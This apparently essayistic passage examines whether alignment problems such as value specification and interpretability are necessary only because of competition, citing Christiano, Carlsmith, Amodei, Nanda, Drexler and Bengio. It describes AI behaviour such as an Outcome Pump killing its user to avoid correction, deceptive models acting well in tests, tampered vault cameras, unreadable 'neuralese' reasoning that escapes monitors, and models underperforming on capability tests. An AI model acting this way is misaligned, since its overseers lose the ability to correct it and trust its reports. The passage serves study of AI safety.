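2. Every action changes the world in countless ways, and only human values distinguish the changes people mind from the ones they do not.
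3. So a limited AI needs a definition of human values.

Carlsmith describes a similar argument about doing what a user intends. Someone who asks for a cancer cure doesn't want one that leads to results they would later regret. If the user really intends everything to fit their considered values, an AI apparently has to know those values to carry out even a simple request.

The Outcome Pump illustrates the difficulty with premise 1. It has an Emergency Regret Button and avoids futures in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button after the explosion, a burning beam falls and kills them. This fully satisfies the device's instructions, because a dead user cannot press the button. The button was meant to make the device responsive to correction, but the device can satisfy its instructions by preventing correction.

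Yet fixing this fault does not obviously require specifying a whole morality. To make the machine leave the button alone, a designer must change how it treats the button and the person pressing it. That may be very hard for other reasons, but the designer does not need to answer Yudkowsky's questions about whether saving your mother would be worth the life of the family dog, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue.

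None of the three steps mentions a rival, so the argument passes the deletion test as stated. Whether its conclusion is true depends on what the AI can do. A program that only plays chess does not need a definition of manipulation. A system that proposes designs for engineers to inspect may not need one either, because the engineers apply their own values when they decide what to build.

An AI agent acting on its own in ordinary life needs to know more about human values, but perhaps not much more than a decent person knows. Carlsmith imagines deciding whether to kill Bob's grandmother in the course of rescuing her from a fire. You only have to consider what Bob would say if you asked him, not what he would think if he had a brain the size of a galaxy. Most of the disasters people fear from AI are obviously wrong in the same way, and recognizing them would not require answering a subtle question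 about anyone's values.

The argument is strongest for superintelligent systems, which may have options that no existing norm covers. For example, it may be unclear whether an extremely persuasive AI is manipulating people or giving them good arguments. Carlsmith thinks that preventing the flagrant cases would help a lot, since borderline manipulation is usually less bad, but he admits that some borderline cases could have enormous stakes. He also expects adequately aligned systems to extend human concepts in ways people would endorse, though not necessarily perfectly.

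The word "definition" in step 3 therefore covers both a working grasp of common norms and a complete account of human values, which are very different. Useful agents plausibly need the former, with or without competition. The argument does not show that they need a complete account, even when they are very capable. If a complete account became necessary at some high level of capability, a developer without rivals could stay below that level, but a developer in a race might not be able to.

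### Superhuman judgement

Christiano's argument in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* starts from how developers train AI. If they want an AI to plan cities about as well as a human, they can reward it for plans that sound good to people. It is unclear how they could train it to plan cities much better than any human. They could try its ideas out and report which ones worked, but that would take billions of dollars. The argument has four steps:

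1. On tasks whose results are hard to measure, human feedback can train an AI only up to about human level.
2. To do better, the AI needs a guide to what people want that is more reliable than their immediate judgement.
3. People cannot simply settle for human-level AI, because this would last only while everyone with access to AI held back.
4. So researchers must find such a guide.

Premise 3 is the instability objection that the deletion test removed earlier. Without that premise, only the loss of value remains, so the safety argument depends on competition.

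Even if developers face rivals, it doesn't quite follow that they must specify human values. Competition rewards some superhuman abilities much more than others. A company gains an advantage by making money and an army by winning battles. The results of both provide feedback, so developers may reach superhuman performance at such tasks without any theory of human values. A rival's superiority is less threatening at the tasks that do require specifying values, such as maintaining law and order or helping people understand what they want.

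Christiano worries that if AI systems become superhuman at earning money or impressing people while harder-to-measure work stays at human level, society may head in a direction that does not reflect anyone's values. Competition plays an indirect role here. Human-level judgement might be good enough to regulate human-level companies but not superhuman ones, so the pressure on regulators depends on how far companies have automated measurable work.

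Premise 2 also leaves several possibilities open. Christiano lists three approaches that might scale to superhuman performance:

- **Inferring preferences from behaviour.** This is called inverse reinforcement learning. An AI would work out what people want from what they do, then pursue it with superhuman intelligence. To do so it has to model how human behaviour relates to human preferences, which is difficult because people make mistakes. Christiano calls this a much more ambitious form of the method than researchers usually discuss.
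- **Iterated amplification.** A group of people or AI systems can be smarter than any one member. Developers could use the group's judgement to train a more capable system, then repeat the process with groups of those systems.
- **Inferring preferences from deliberation.** An AI would study the steps people take when they think about a question, then carry out a much longer version of the same thinking.

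Only the first approach clearly requires an explicit representation of what people value. In iterated amplification, the group has to preserve its members' preferences, but nobody has to write them down. One could still call this value specification in a broad sense, since the final system acts on human preferences it learned in training, but this requirement is much weaker than stating human values correctly in advance. Christiano wrote in 2017 that it was completely unclear how hard the problem was, so his list shows that alternatives are conceivable but not that any of them works.

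### Long-term planning

Another argument depends on rivals from its first step. It develops Wei Dai's objection that an AI which defers to its user's short-term preferences may be unable to compete:

1. Some rivals will run AI systems that plan far ahead for goals of their own.
2. A safe AI that acts only on its user's short-term wishes leaves the long-term planning to the user.
3. A human planner will lose to a superhuman one.
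4. So a safe AI must plan for its user's long-term goals, which someone must first specify.

If we delete premise 1, human planning is still slow, but there are no rivals to lose to, so the argument clearly fails the deletion test. Even when rivals exist, though, competition may not force developers to specify long-term goals.

Christiano distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning. In ambitious learning, an AI learns what a person wants from the distant future, well enough to keep pursuing it sensibly if that person died tomorrow. In narrow learning, it learns the person's nearer aims, such as finding a cheaper supplier without having any orders arrive late. Narrow learning looks much easier, but it leaves the user to decide on long-term goals, and the worry in premise 2 is that users make such decisions badly.

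Wei Dai gives the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may know that your opponent is gaining better positions, yet be unable to stop it except by handing every move to your own AI that plays to win. If the wider world resembles chess, people who insist on guiding their AI by their short-term wishes will lose to those who don't.

Christiano replies that a safe AI can plan ahead without knowing its user's final goals. Even in the worst case, where it understands nothing about the user, it could look for a strategy useful for a wide range of long-term goals. It could then put the user in a good position to influence the world and ask later what to do with that influence.

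The chess example fits this reply well. Anyone can specify what winning is, so you can hand your moves to an AI without telling it what you will do with the prize money. Similarly, if influence is useful for nearly every goal, an AI can compete for it without a complete account of its owner's values.

Two difficulties remain, though neither requires ambitious value learning. First, the AI needs a grasp of narrow values and common norms to know which harms its user would consider serious. Someone who wants more influence, for example, probably does not want to get it through murder. Second, a user who cannot follow any of the AI's moves may be unable to tell whether it is still acquiring influence on their behalf. Christiano writes that an AI which asks what behaviour is best by a person's values will never be robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of those values. Wei Dai asks how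 an AI could then look for a strategy that is good for its user and still accept correction. If Christiano is right about corrigibility, specifying the user's values more accurately would not secure the user's control.

Rohin Shah's alternative is to build AI systems without long-term goals. These systems would learn how to behave normally in human society. They would speed up technological progress and help people make better decisions, while humans stay in charge of the overall direction. If people eventually want an AI that settles space and pursues their values there without supervision, they can first take time to work out what those values are, then use better tools to specify them and solve the harder alignment problem.

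Shah leaves open how much coordination this would take. Norm-following systems might give up little competitiveness, in which case his plan could succeed in a competitive world. Or powerful unaligned AI might be so easy to build that only strong global coordination could prevent it. Whether step 4 is true depends on which of these is closer to reality, and that is partly an empirical question about how useful autonomy is.

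### An honest question-answerer

Carlsmith proposes another way to get the benefits of knowing people's values without making those values an AI's goal. Suppose people had an honest oracle, meaning an AI or other reliable process that answers questions as truthfully as it can. Before letting a different AI carry out a plan, they could ask the oracle whether the plan would lead to anything they would immediately regret. They could also ask what ten copies of themselves would conclude after debating the plan, or whether there is something about it they would want to know.

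Carlsmith thinks this would give people nearly everything a theory of their ideal values could. He thinks a person's values on reflection may not be a single well-defined thing. There are only facts about what the person would think after various hypothetical processes, and what they would think about those processes after undergoing others. An honest oracle could report these facts, and people would have to decide which of them should have authority.

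The proposal avoids specifying human values by relying on a solution to a different alignment problem, making an oracle honest. Honesty is a less demanding requirement than sharing someone's deepest values, but Carlsmith acknowledges that such an oracle could be dangerous and extremely difficult to create. Honesty also has borderline cases, although he suspects that a good enough concept of it is simpler than the full detail of human values. He suggests that more limited oracles may be easier to train, such as ones that only predict physically possible futures or only answer precisely specified questions.

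Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could teach people how to build an advanced technology, so that people understand why it works, instead of building it for them. This takes time, and he adds that competitiveness is an issue.

How much the delay from consulting an oracle matters depends on the work. Suppose people need an hour to question the oracle before approving a decision. In a six-month drug trial, that hour adds about 0.02% to the total time. In a contest with an autonomous rival that decides in one second, the safe system would make one decision while its rival made 3,600. People might approve general policies in advance instead of individual decisions, but they would then have to anticipate more of what could go wrong. An honest oracle could therefore be adequate for medical research but far too slow for a fast-moving conflict.

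### Does it help that AI systems understand human values?

In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky writes that he never claimed it would be very difficult to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. His point concerned how much information developers have to get into what the AI wants. Today's language models, unlike the Outcome Pump, can usually explain why blowing up a building is a bad way to rescue someone inside it, but on his account this does not refute the fragility argument.

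He has also argued, in reply to commenters, that an accurate judge of human values would not be enough, because developers would still have to connect it to the AI. For example, if the AI's goal is for a human judge to press a button, it may discover that it can get the button pressed by drugging the judge or by having a robot press it instead.

This defence is sound because the fragility argument concerns an AI's goals, and a system can model human values accurately without pursuing them. Modelling those values better does little to make an optimiser safe if people can't correct it.

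A model that predicts whether people would object to a plan does more for the alternatives to specifying human values. It could be a useful check on an AI that follows norms but a terrible target for one that maximises a score. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model judges 99.9% of plans correctly. If an AI with no wish to deceive anyone submits ten ordinary plans, the chance that the model misjudges any of them is about 1%. If a powerful optimiser searches a million plans for the one the model rates highest, the model will misjudge about a thousand of them, and the search may well select one whose rating is far too generous.

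The contrast between values and facts is a reason for caution even in the more favourable case. If goodness has no simple core, a model's sensible answers about burning buildings are weak evidence of how it would judge situations unlike any in its training. Still, a model that predicts what Bob would say if asked already has much of the knowledge a norm-following system needs. This weakens the claim that limited systems first require a theory of human values, at least in settings that people know well.

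### A verdict on each argument

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fragility of value | Rests on another premise | It assumes an AI that nobody can restrain or correct. Competition is one reason to build such an AI, but convenience could also lead people to depend on one. |
| Limited systems need values anyway | The modest version stands without competition | Useful agents need a grasp of common norms. The claim that they need a complete definition of values rests on the further premise that partial knowledge is inadequate. |
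| Superhuman judgement | Rests on competition | Without rivals, people could renounce superhuman performance safely, though they would lose its benefits. |
| Long-term planning | Rests on competition | Without rivals, nobody is outplanned. With them, the argument also has to show that an AI cannot gain influence for its user without knowing the user's final goals. |

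## Does the case for interpretability depend on competition?

Developers who know exactly what they want an AI to do still need a way to tell whether the model they have trained will do it. Engineers write the training procedure, but it produces billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from looking at them how the model will behave. Many researchers conclude that AI cannot be safe until people can understand these internal workings.

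### Behaviour in untested situations

The argument has five steps:

1. Developers can test a model in only some of the situations it will face.
2. A capable model that meant to deceive its developers would behave well in tests, whatever it intended to do later.
3. So good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a capable model, and developers who want strong evidence have to examine its internal workings.
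4. Someone will build such a model and use it where bad behaviour would be catastrophic.
5. So researchers must solve interpretability.

Step 1 is a problem even with an honest model. Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 tests, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will meet. A standard statistical rule then gives 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 0.03% of those situations. Over a million uses, that still allows for up to about 300 failures.

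Step 2 removes even this assurance, because if the model behaves differently in tests, they are no longer a random sample of its behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares relying on a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You might learn something from how they answer, but the method is obviously unreliable. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company with a large interpretability team.

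Step 3 is about evidence of safety, not safety itself. As Carlsmith points out, success strictly requires only that an AI system has the right properties, not that anyone knows it does. So if even one safe but opaque model is possible at the required capability, interpretability is not necessary in the sense defined earlier. The argument makes better sense if a design counts as admissible only when its developers have good reason to believe it is safe. That is a reasonable demand, since few people would want to depend on luck.

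The first three steps describe what developers should know before they rely on an opaque model, and they apply equally to a developer with no rivals. But they do not show that anyone has to rely on such a model; step 4 adds that assumption.

### Turning down the particle accelerator

Christiano gave an example of the choice in his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they reject all such proposals, he says, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do."

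Rejecting the design is a sidestep, meaning a plan that reaches safety without solving the problem said to be necessary, because it doesn't require anyone to read the AI's internals. It does reduce capability, since physicists get only the accelerators whose designs they can follow. If people can follow 95 of every 100 proposals, and the other five are only slightly better than the alternatives, they lose little. If most of the best proposals are incomprehensible, they lose much of what they wanted the AI for.

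"Permanently" may be too strong. Physicists who reject the design this year could study the argument and approve it in ten years, so they lose the accelerator for good only if human understanding never catches up. How much the delay matters depends on what the AI is designing. Waiting ten years for an accelerator holds up some physics research, but a government that waits that long for a weapon may become vulnerable to one that did not wait.

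Christiano used the example to introduce a proposal called debate, in which a second AI attacks the first one's design and the two argue before a human judge. The judge only has to decide the points on which the two AIs disagree, not work out the whole justification. If honest arguments tend to win, which Christiano considered an open question, people could safely approve designs that they could not have evaluated alone. He found it intimidating to imagine a judge who knows no calculus deciding between two quantum physicists. Still, debate could reduce the disadvantage of refusal without anyone reading a model's internals.

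### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, look for a way to approve such plans safely. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, describes a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a large number of sensors and mechanical devices. An AI operates the building as follows:

1. A model called the predictor takes footage from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
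2. People rate the predicted footage according to how safe the diamond looks, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. The system searches for the sequence of actions with the highest rating and carries it out.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for any human to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there, and the footage would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly without in some sense representing the swap or the tampering, so the information people need is somewhere inside the model. The problem is how to train the model to report it.

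Developers could add a "reporter", an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They could train it on simple cases, where people know the right answer, but this wouldn't ensure honest answers in harder cases, because two very different reporters would pass the training. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers except when people are wrong, which is when the reporter matters most.

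Christiano and colleagues set two requirements for any solution. It must work in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if there is even one plausible way for training to go wrong. It must also be competitive with what they call the unaligned benchmark, the model that developers would have trained without the reporter. The new model must need only slightly more computing power to train, run in about the same time, and do its original job about as well. Together, these requirements rule out several simpler solutions.

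| Simpler answer | Why the authors are not satisfied | Does this depend on competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Install more cameras and sensors | A sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and people would be in a constant contest with their own AI | No |
| Train the reporter on easy questions only | Training might produce a human simulator | No |
| Avoid AI that makes plans nobody can follow | Someone may deploy it anyway | Yes |
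| Use AI to speed up science until people know what the predictor knows | This may take far more computing power than training the predictor | Yes |
| Use opaque models only for narrow tasks | Broad opaque models may be so useful that people have strong incentives to build them | Largely, though people may also want the benefits for themselves |

The proposal to speed up science shows most clearly how much the demand for competitiveness matters. If people understood everything the predictor had learned, they could label the difficult cases correctly, and a human simulator would no longer be a problem. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that AI assistants could do this research safely and explain the results. They object that a model that explains its predictions may be more expensive to train than one that only predicts. AlphaFold, for example, predicts how proteins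 fold, and a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might be far more expensive to train.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor costs $100 million to train and the explaining system costs $1 billion. A developer without rivals might pay the difference or wait for computing to get cheaper, but the proposal would still fail by the paper's standard.

They then consider searching directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions, so that nobody has to discover it through research. They worry that the best model may have no place for familiar concepts such as "diamond", leaving people with an excellent predictor they could not understand, which is the interpretability problem again. They compare this to aliens handing us the code for a simulation of our universe. We might need tens of thousands of years to discover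 that code ourselves, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts correspond to things we know.

The paper seeks a competitive solution because less cautious developers may deploy the most effective systems despite the risk. Christiano gave the same reason earlier for competitive methods in general. The hope is to "remove the economic incentives to take risky actions", even if the facts about AI are very unfavourable.

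This is a good reason to look for such a solution, but it does not show that safety requires one. The paper states that it does not claim its method is necessary for aligning powerful AI. It also describes another hope held by optimistic researchers, that people can train only weaker systems whose work they can check, and use them to reach a more stable situation. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. Soon afterwards, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* said the bad cases might or might not come up in practice.

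### Amodei on need and on timing

Amodei makes two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. One, which he argues for without mentioning competitors, is that people need to understand powerful AI before they depend on it. Because models are opaque, developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power, and they struggle even to find good evidence either way. They also cannot be sure that they have blocked every request that would draw dangerous information from a model. He expects powerful AI systems to be central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy, and he considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work.

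He also observes that people already decline to use opaque models. Some businesses keep them out of high-stakes financial work and safety-critical settings because nobody can put firm limits on their errors. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which can rule out an opaque model. A lender who obeys such a law does not lose business to less scrupulous lenders if the authorities enforce it against them too. The example shows that businesses can keep refusing to use opaque models when the same rule binds all of them, although mortgage lending is much easier to police than the development of powerful AI.

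Amodei also described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5–10 years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He proposed export controls on chips, which he thought could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead over China. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability. If both sides reached powerful AI at the same time, he expected geopolitics to make any slowdown essentially impossible.

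His dates imply that interpretability would arrive three to nine years after powerful AI, so a lead of one or two years would be too short. He also gave a more hopeful date, Anthropic's goal of having interpretability reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He thinks partial progress helps too, because each advance makes it possible to find more faults. Even so, his dates are a better argument for not deploying the most powerful systems on schedule than for expecting interpretability to be ready in time.

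Amodei did not think that was realistic. He called technological progress "inexorable", and doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down, given how much money they could make. The deadline therefore comes from commercial incentives as well as international rivalry. Without these pressures, researchers could spend ten years on a programme if it needed that long. People would still need to understand a powerful model before depending on it, but their only reason to hurry would be impatience for its benefits.

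The one exception he allowed was that companies might just barely manage to slow down if they had truly compelling evidence of danger, and he thought interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. If he is right, interpretability research could ease the competition that makes it urgent. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* was somewhat sceptical that evidence from inside a model, as opposed to its behaviour, would convince other people that the model was deceptive.

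### Would reading a model's internals be reliable enough?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, rejects the inference in step 3. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he says he used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that argument applies a double standard, because its supporters reject behavioural tests on the grounds that such tests can never be conclusive, without asking whether interpretability can do better.

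Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million "features", which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found at most about 3%. Finding a deceptive plan among the known features would be informative, but finding none would not rule one out, because it may be among the other 97%.

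Nanda suggests that a highly reliable method might be one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He does not expect current research approaches to achieve this for superintelligence, whether they look at internals or behaviour. He recommends combining many imperfect methods. Suppose that each method catches 80% of dangerous models and that their errors are completely independent. Two methods together would miss 4%, and it would take five to reach 99.9%. Real methods probably share some blind spots, so the true number would be higher. Interpretability is valuable on this view because it is likely to make different mistakes from behavioural tests. (Nanda later added that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.)

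If Nanda is right, no known design for a superintelligence would give its developers good reason to believe it is safe, with or without interpretability. Interpretability is then necessary only in the trivial sense described earlier, which is a reason to change the plan. Nanda lists three remaining options: people can choose not to create superintelligence, rely on earlier AI systems to discover better methods, or deploy it without reliable safeguards and hope for the best. The first is the particle accelerator decision on a much larger scale.

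Several commenters on the post argued for a lower standard for interpretability. One suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations accounted for at most 20–50% of the tiny pieces of models they were meant to explain. A third argued that researchers need not find every trace of deception, because if each generation of AI helps to align the next, it may be enough to know whether deception is increasing or decreasing. That would be much easier to measure, but the commenter conceded that it could become a truly hard problem if the underlying assumptions were wrong.

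Nanda has since moved further from the original ambition. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he says his team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to work it can test on current ones. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarised his view as "the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead". In the interview, Nanda speaks highly of probes, simple classifiers that detect a particular kind of internal activity. An older critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, went further and argued that most things people want to do with interpretability are probably better done without it.

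These are forecasts about research, and Nanda cautions that he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. But the forecasts make it risky to assume that interpretability can ever be solved, in the sense of being able to certify any model, however capable.

### Models that people can already read

Another option is to build systems that people can understand from the start. A bank could decide on loans with a formula that has six inputs and a published weight for each, and any clerk could check the result without reverse-engineering anything. It is difficult to make a system this transparent that is also as capable as a large AI model. One commenter on Nanda's post imagined learning how an opaque model produces its intelligence and then building a new model from the parts people understand, but did not expect this soon. The vault example also suggests a limit, since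 the best predictions may depend on concepts that people do not have.

Developers can also have a model write out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers. A person or another AI can then read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes this as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The written reasoning may not reflect everything that influenced the answer. Nanda still considers the method promising, because a model working at the limit of its abilities probably has to write down important intermediate steps.

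People can read a model's reasoning without understanding the numbers inside the model, but only if developers keep building models that reason in text. Competition may discourage them from doing so. If a model chooses each piece of text from 100,000 possibilities, that piece carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal state that produced it may consist of thousands of numbers. A model that passed such states directly from one step to the next could carry forward much more information, and might reason better or with less computation. Researchers call this kind of unreadable reasoning "neuralese".

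A developer who adopts neuralese gets the whole benefit of any improvement in performance, while the added risk of losing control of AI falls on everyone. A developer who keeps to text might lose customers to those who adopt neuralese. A commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy, thought it reasonably likely that the models most in need of monitoring would reason in ways people cannot observe. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had decreased, though competition may not have been the cause.

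Competition could therefore stop developers from relying on readable reasoning as a way around the interpretability problem. They might keep to text, voluntarily or by agreement, if neuralese turned out to be only slightly better, but if it were much better, each would need some assurance that the others were not switching.

### If developers could decline opaque models

Steps 1 to 3 pass the deletion test, although Nanda doubts whether internal evidence can be strong enough. Step 4 fails because a developer without rivals would not need to use an opaque model for the sake of safety, though greed or impatience might still tempt it to. The argument that researchers must solve interpretability therefore depends on competition. But if anyone puts a powerful, opaque AI in a position to cause a catastrophe, they need better evidence than ordinary tests provide, whether or not they have competitors.

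Some other reasons for studying interpretability also don't depend on competition. Amodei hopes it will help biologists learn from models that predict DNA and protein data, and help people judge whether AI systems are conscious. These are good reasons to do the research, but they do not make it necessary for avoiding a loss of control.

A developer that declines to use a powerful opaque model still has to confirm that the weaker model it uses instead is safe. This is difficult because weaker models trained in the usual way are opaque too. The developer also has to know that the model really is weak, and a test can underestimate a model's abilities if the model doesn't make a full effort.

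However, the evidence can be weaker if a failure would do less damage. Suppose engineers use a model a million times and inspect every design it produces. Ten thousand clean tests would not rule out 300 failures in those million uses, but the engineers could catch most of them and correct the rest later. Now suppose that one failure would permanently end human control. The failure rate would have to be less than one in 100 million to keep the chance of this below 1% over a million uses. Confirming that rate would take about 300 million clean tests, and the model would have to behave in tests exactly as it does elsewhere.

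Nanda likewise expects early transformative systems to be far easier to evaluate and control than superintelligence, though still potentially very dangerous. Interpretability could help with them, but so could reading their written reasoning and having people inspect their work. A developer could keep choosing weaker models until these methods were good enough, but if it had rivals, those models would also have to be useful enough to keep it safe from them.

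## Could less capable but safer systems be enough?

A developer who cannot solve value specification or interpretability might build a weaker system that doesn't require solving either. Whether this would be enough for safety depends on what the developer plans to do with the system, because some plans can work with much weaker systems than others.

### Five plans for success

Wei Dai once sorted the outcomes that safety researchers say they are working towards into five "success stories":

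- **Sovereign singleton.** An autonomous, superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to some specification of human values.
- **Pivotal tool.** An AI that answers questions or performs tasks carries out one pivotal act, then stops and waits for instructions.
- **Corrigible contender.** An AI with no long-term preferences of its own serves its users' short-term preferences. It competes with other systems, including any unaligned ones, for resources and influence.
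- **Interim quality-of-life improver.** World powers agree to limit AI while researchers work on safety. Meanwhile, people use limited and relatively safe systems to cure diseases and solve technical problems.
- **Research assistant.** A project that is ahead of its competitors builds AI systems to help with its research, which extends its lead.

Three of the seven properties on which Wei Dai compared these stories concern competition:

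| | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Corrigible contender | Interim quality-of-life improver | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Required capability advantage over competing agents** | High | High | None | None | Low |
| **Tolerates a loss of capability for safety** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| **Assumes strong global coordination** | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Of the five plans, only the corrigible contender allows no loss of capability, so only that plan requires safe AI to be competitive. Someone who says a method is useless because it would make AI less competitive is therefore assuming that plan.

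The other four plans still have to deal with rivals. Suppose that safety lowers performance by 15 points and the best unsafe systems score 100. A project whose technology would otherwise score 140 still scores 125, so the singleton and the pivotal tool can accept the loss. A contender that starts level with its rivals drops to 85. The quality-of-life improver could get by with a score of 85, but only because governments are holding everyone else back. If nobody gets far ahead and governments don't agree on limits, the contender may be the only plan left, and the requirement to match unsafe systems then applies in full.

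Wei Dai also mentioned two other combinations, a sovereign contender and a corrigible singleton, but left them out of the comparison. Presumably the sovereign contender could not tolerate a loss of capability either, while the corrigible singleton could. If so, whether a system can tolerate the loss depends on whether it has to compete with equals and has little to do with corrigibility.

Wei Dai credited the quality-of-life improver to Rohin Shah. Shah replied that the need for coordination is "more of a free variable", since it depends on how competitive his norm-following systems are and how easy it is to build powerful unaligned ones. The "Yes" in the table therefore depends on an assumption about the size of the alignment tax. With a tax of 2 points, the plan might work in a fairly competitive world, but with a tax of 40, it would probably need strict limits on everyone else.

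### Systems that answer questions or perform limited tasks

An obvious way to weaken an AI is to let it give advice but not act. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a tool and used Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the chosen action itself. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can build the tool instead of the agent.

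A tool avoids much of the value specification problem because users apply their own values when they decide whether to follow its advice. It is slower, because nothing happens until someone has read the answer. Tools are good enough when users have time to check the advice, can recognise bad advice, and are not competing with people who skip the check.

Recognising bad advice may be the hardest of these. Some answers are easy to verify even when they are very hard to find, such as the two factors of a large number. But Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists ways other answers could mislead. The summary of a plan might leave out a drawback that matters to humans. An oracle that aims at correct predictions might steer its users towards easy questions, or towards making the world more predictable. And people who have received many good answers may not check the next one closely.

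*Tools want to become agents* describes another problem. Suppose a company asks an AI planning tool for the best plan that stays within the company's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and fast, so the best plan may well put the tool in charge of carrying it out. Following this advice turns the tool into an agent, even though it answered the question correctly. The company can refuse, but it then has to accept a worse plan, and the difference is likely to grow as the AI improves.

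Developers can also let an AI act but limit its task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving it knowledge of only one field, allowing it few kinds of action, or letting it plan only a short time ahead. An AI that can plan only a few hours ahead would struggle to carry out a long plot against its owners, but it would also struggle to run a clinical trial, so people would have to divide long projects into short tasks.

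### Comprehensive AI Services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extends this division of work to the whole economy. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that superintelligent abilities need not be combined in a single agent. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some of these systems develop new services, so the collection can grow to cover any task people want done. It can include agents with limited jobs, but these agents are products of the development process and do not direct it.

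Drexler argues that AI systems could do cancer research without any one system having a cure as its overall goal. The research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients, and different systems could do each one. This is his reply to the familiar worry that a superintelligence told to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on. Ethics rules and regulators already require human approval for experiments on people, so he sees oversight as part of the work, not an extra burden.

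Drexler's proposal avoids both of the problems discussed so far. Nobody has to specify human values for an agent that runs everything. He points out that translation software learned to do what its users want without any formal definition of a good translation. Developers can also limit what a model can do without reading its internals. They can control the information it receives, erase what it has learned by restarting it from an earlier version, or have independently built systems check its work.

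He denies that any of this sacrifices efficiency or generality. He argues that automated research can speed up AI progress without an agent in charge, and that basic research needs little supervision because its results don't directly affect the world. If he is right, the alignment tax is close to zero and his system meets the competitiveness requirement. Even developers who didn't care about safety would then have little practical reason to build a general agent.

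Yet Drexler also expects that someone will build such an agent "unless actively prevented", because many people dream of creating artificial general intelligence and advanced services would make it easier. He is particularly worried about systems told only to make as much money as possible. One critic of the proposal argued that an agent that earns money without supervision would be worth a fortune to its owner, even if services could do everything useful that it does for the wider economy. Drexler's claim that agents offer no compelling value is therefore more plausible for society as a whole than for individuals.

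He also acknowledges that there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that interacting services could begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. His plan would be enough only if advanced services arrived before dangerous agents and people used those services to prepare defences.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and assigns each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by weighing what the theories imply. If *T* stands for a theory, *D* for the data, *X* for a question and *Y* for a possible answer, the probability it tries to estimate is

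**P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)**, summed over all the theories.

Suppose there are two theories of a disease, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. If a drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second, its overall chance of working is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

An ordinary language model also predicts and doesn't obviously want anything, but it learns to predict what people write, and people lie, make mistakes and pursue their own goals. Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early model trained only to predict text, was already good at playing the part of an agent. Scientist AI is meant to treat each sentence in its data as evidence only that someone wrote it, and to estimate separately whether it is true. This is intended to address the problem of the diamond in the vault, where a reporter might describe what people would believe instead of what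 had happened.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, greatly reduces the ability to act, and is meant to remove the goals. The system does not remember earlier questions. Its training objective has a single best solution, so in theory each question has only one right probability, and the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. Users can keep an election forecast from influencing the result by asking what would happen in a world where the AI did not exist.

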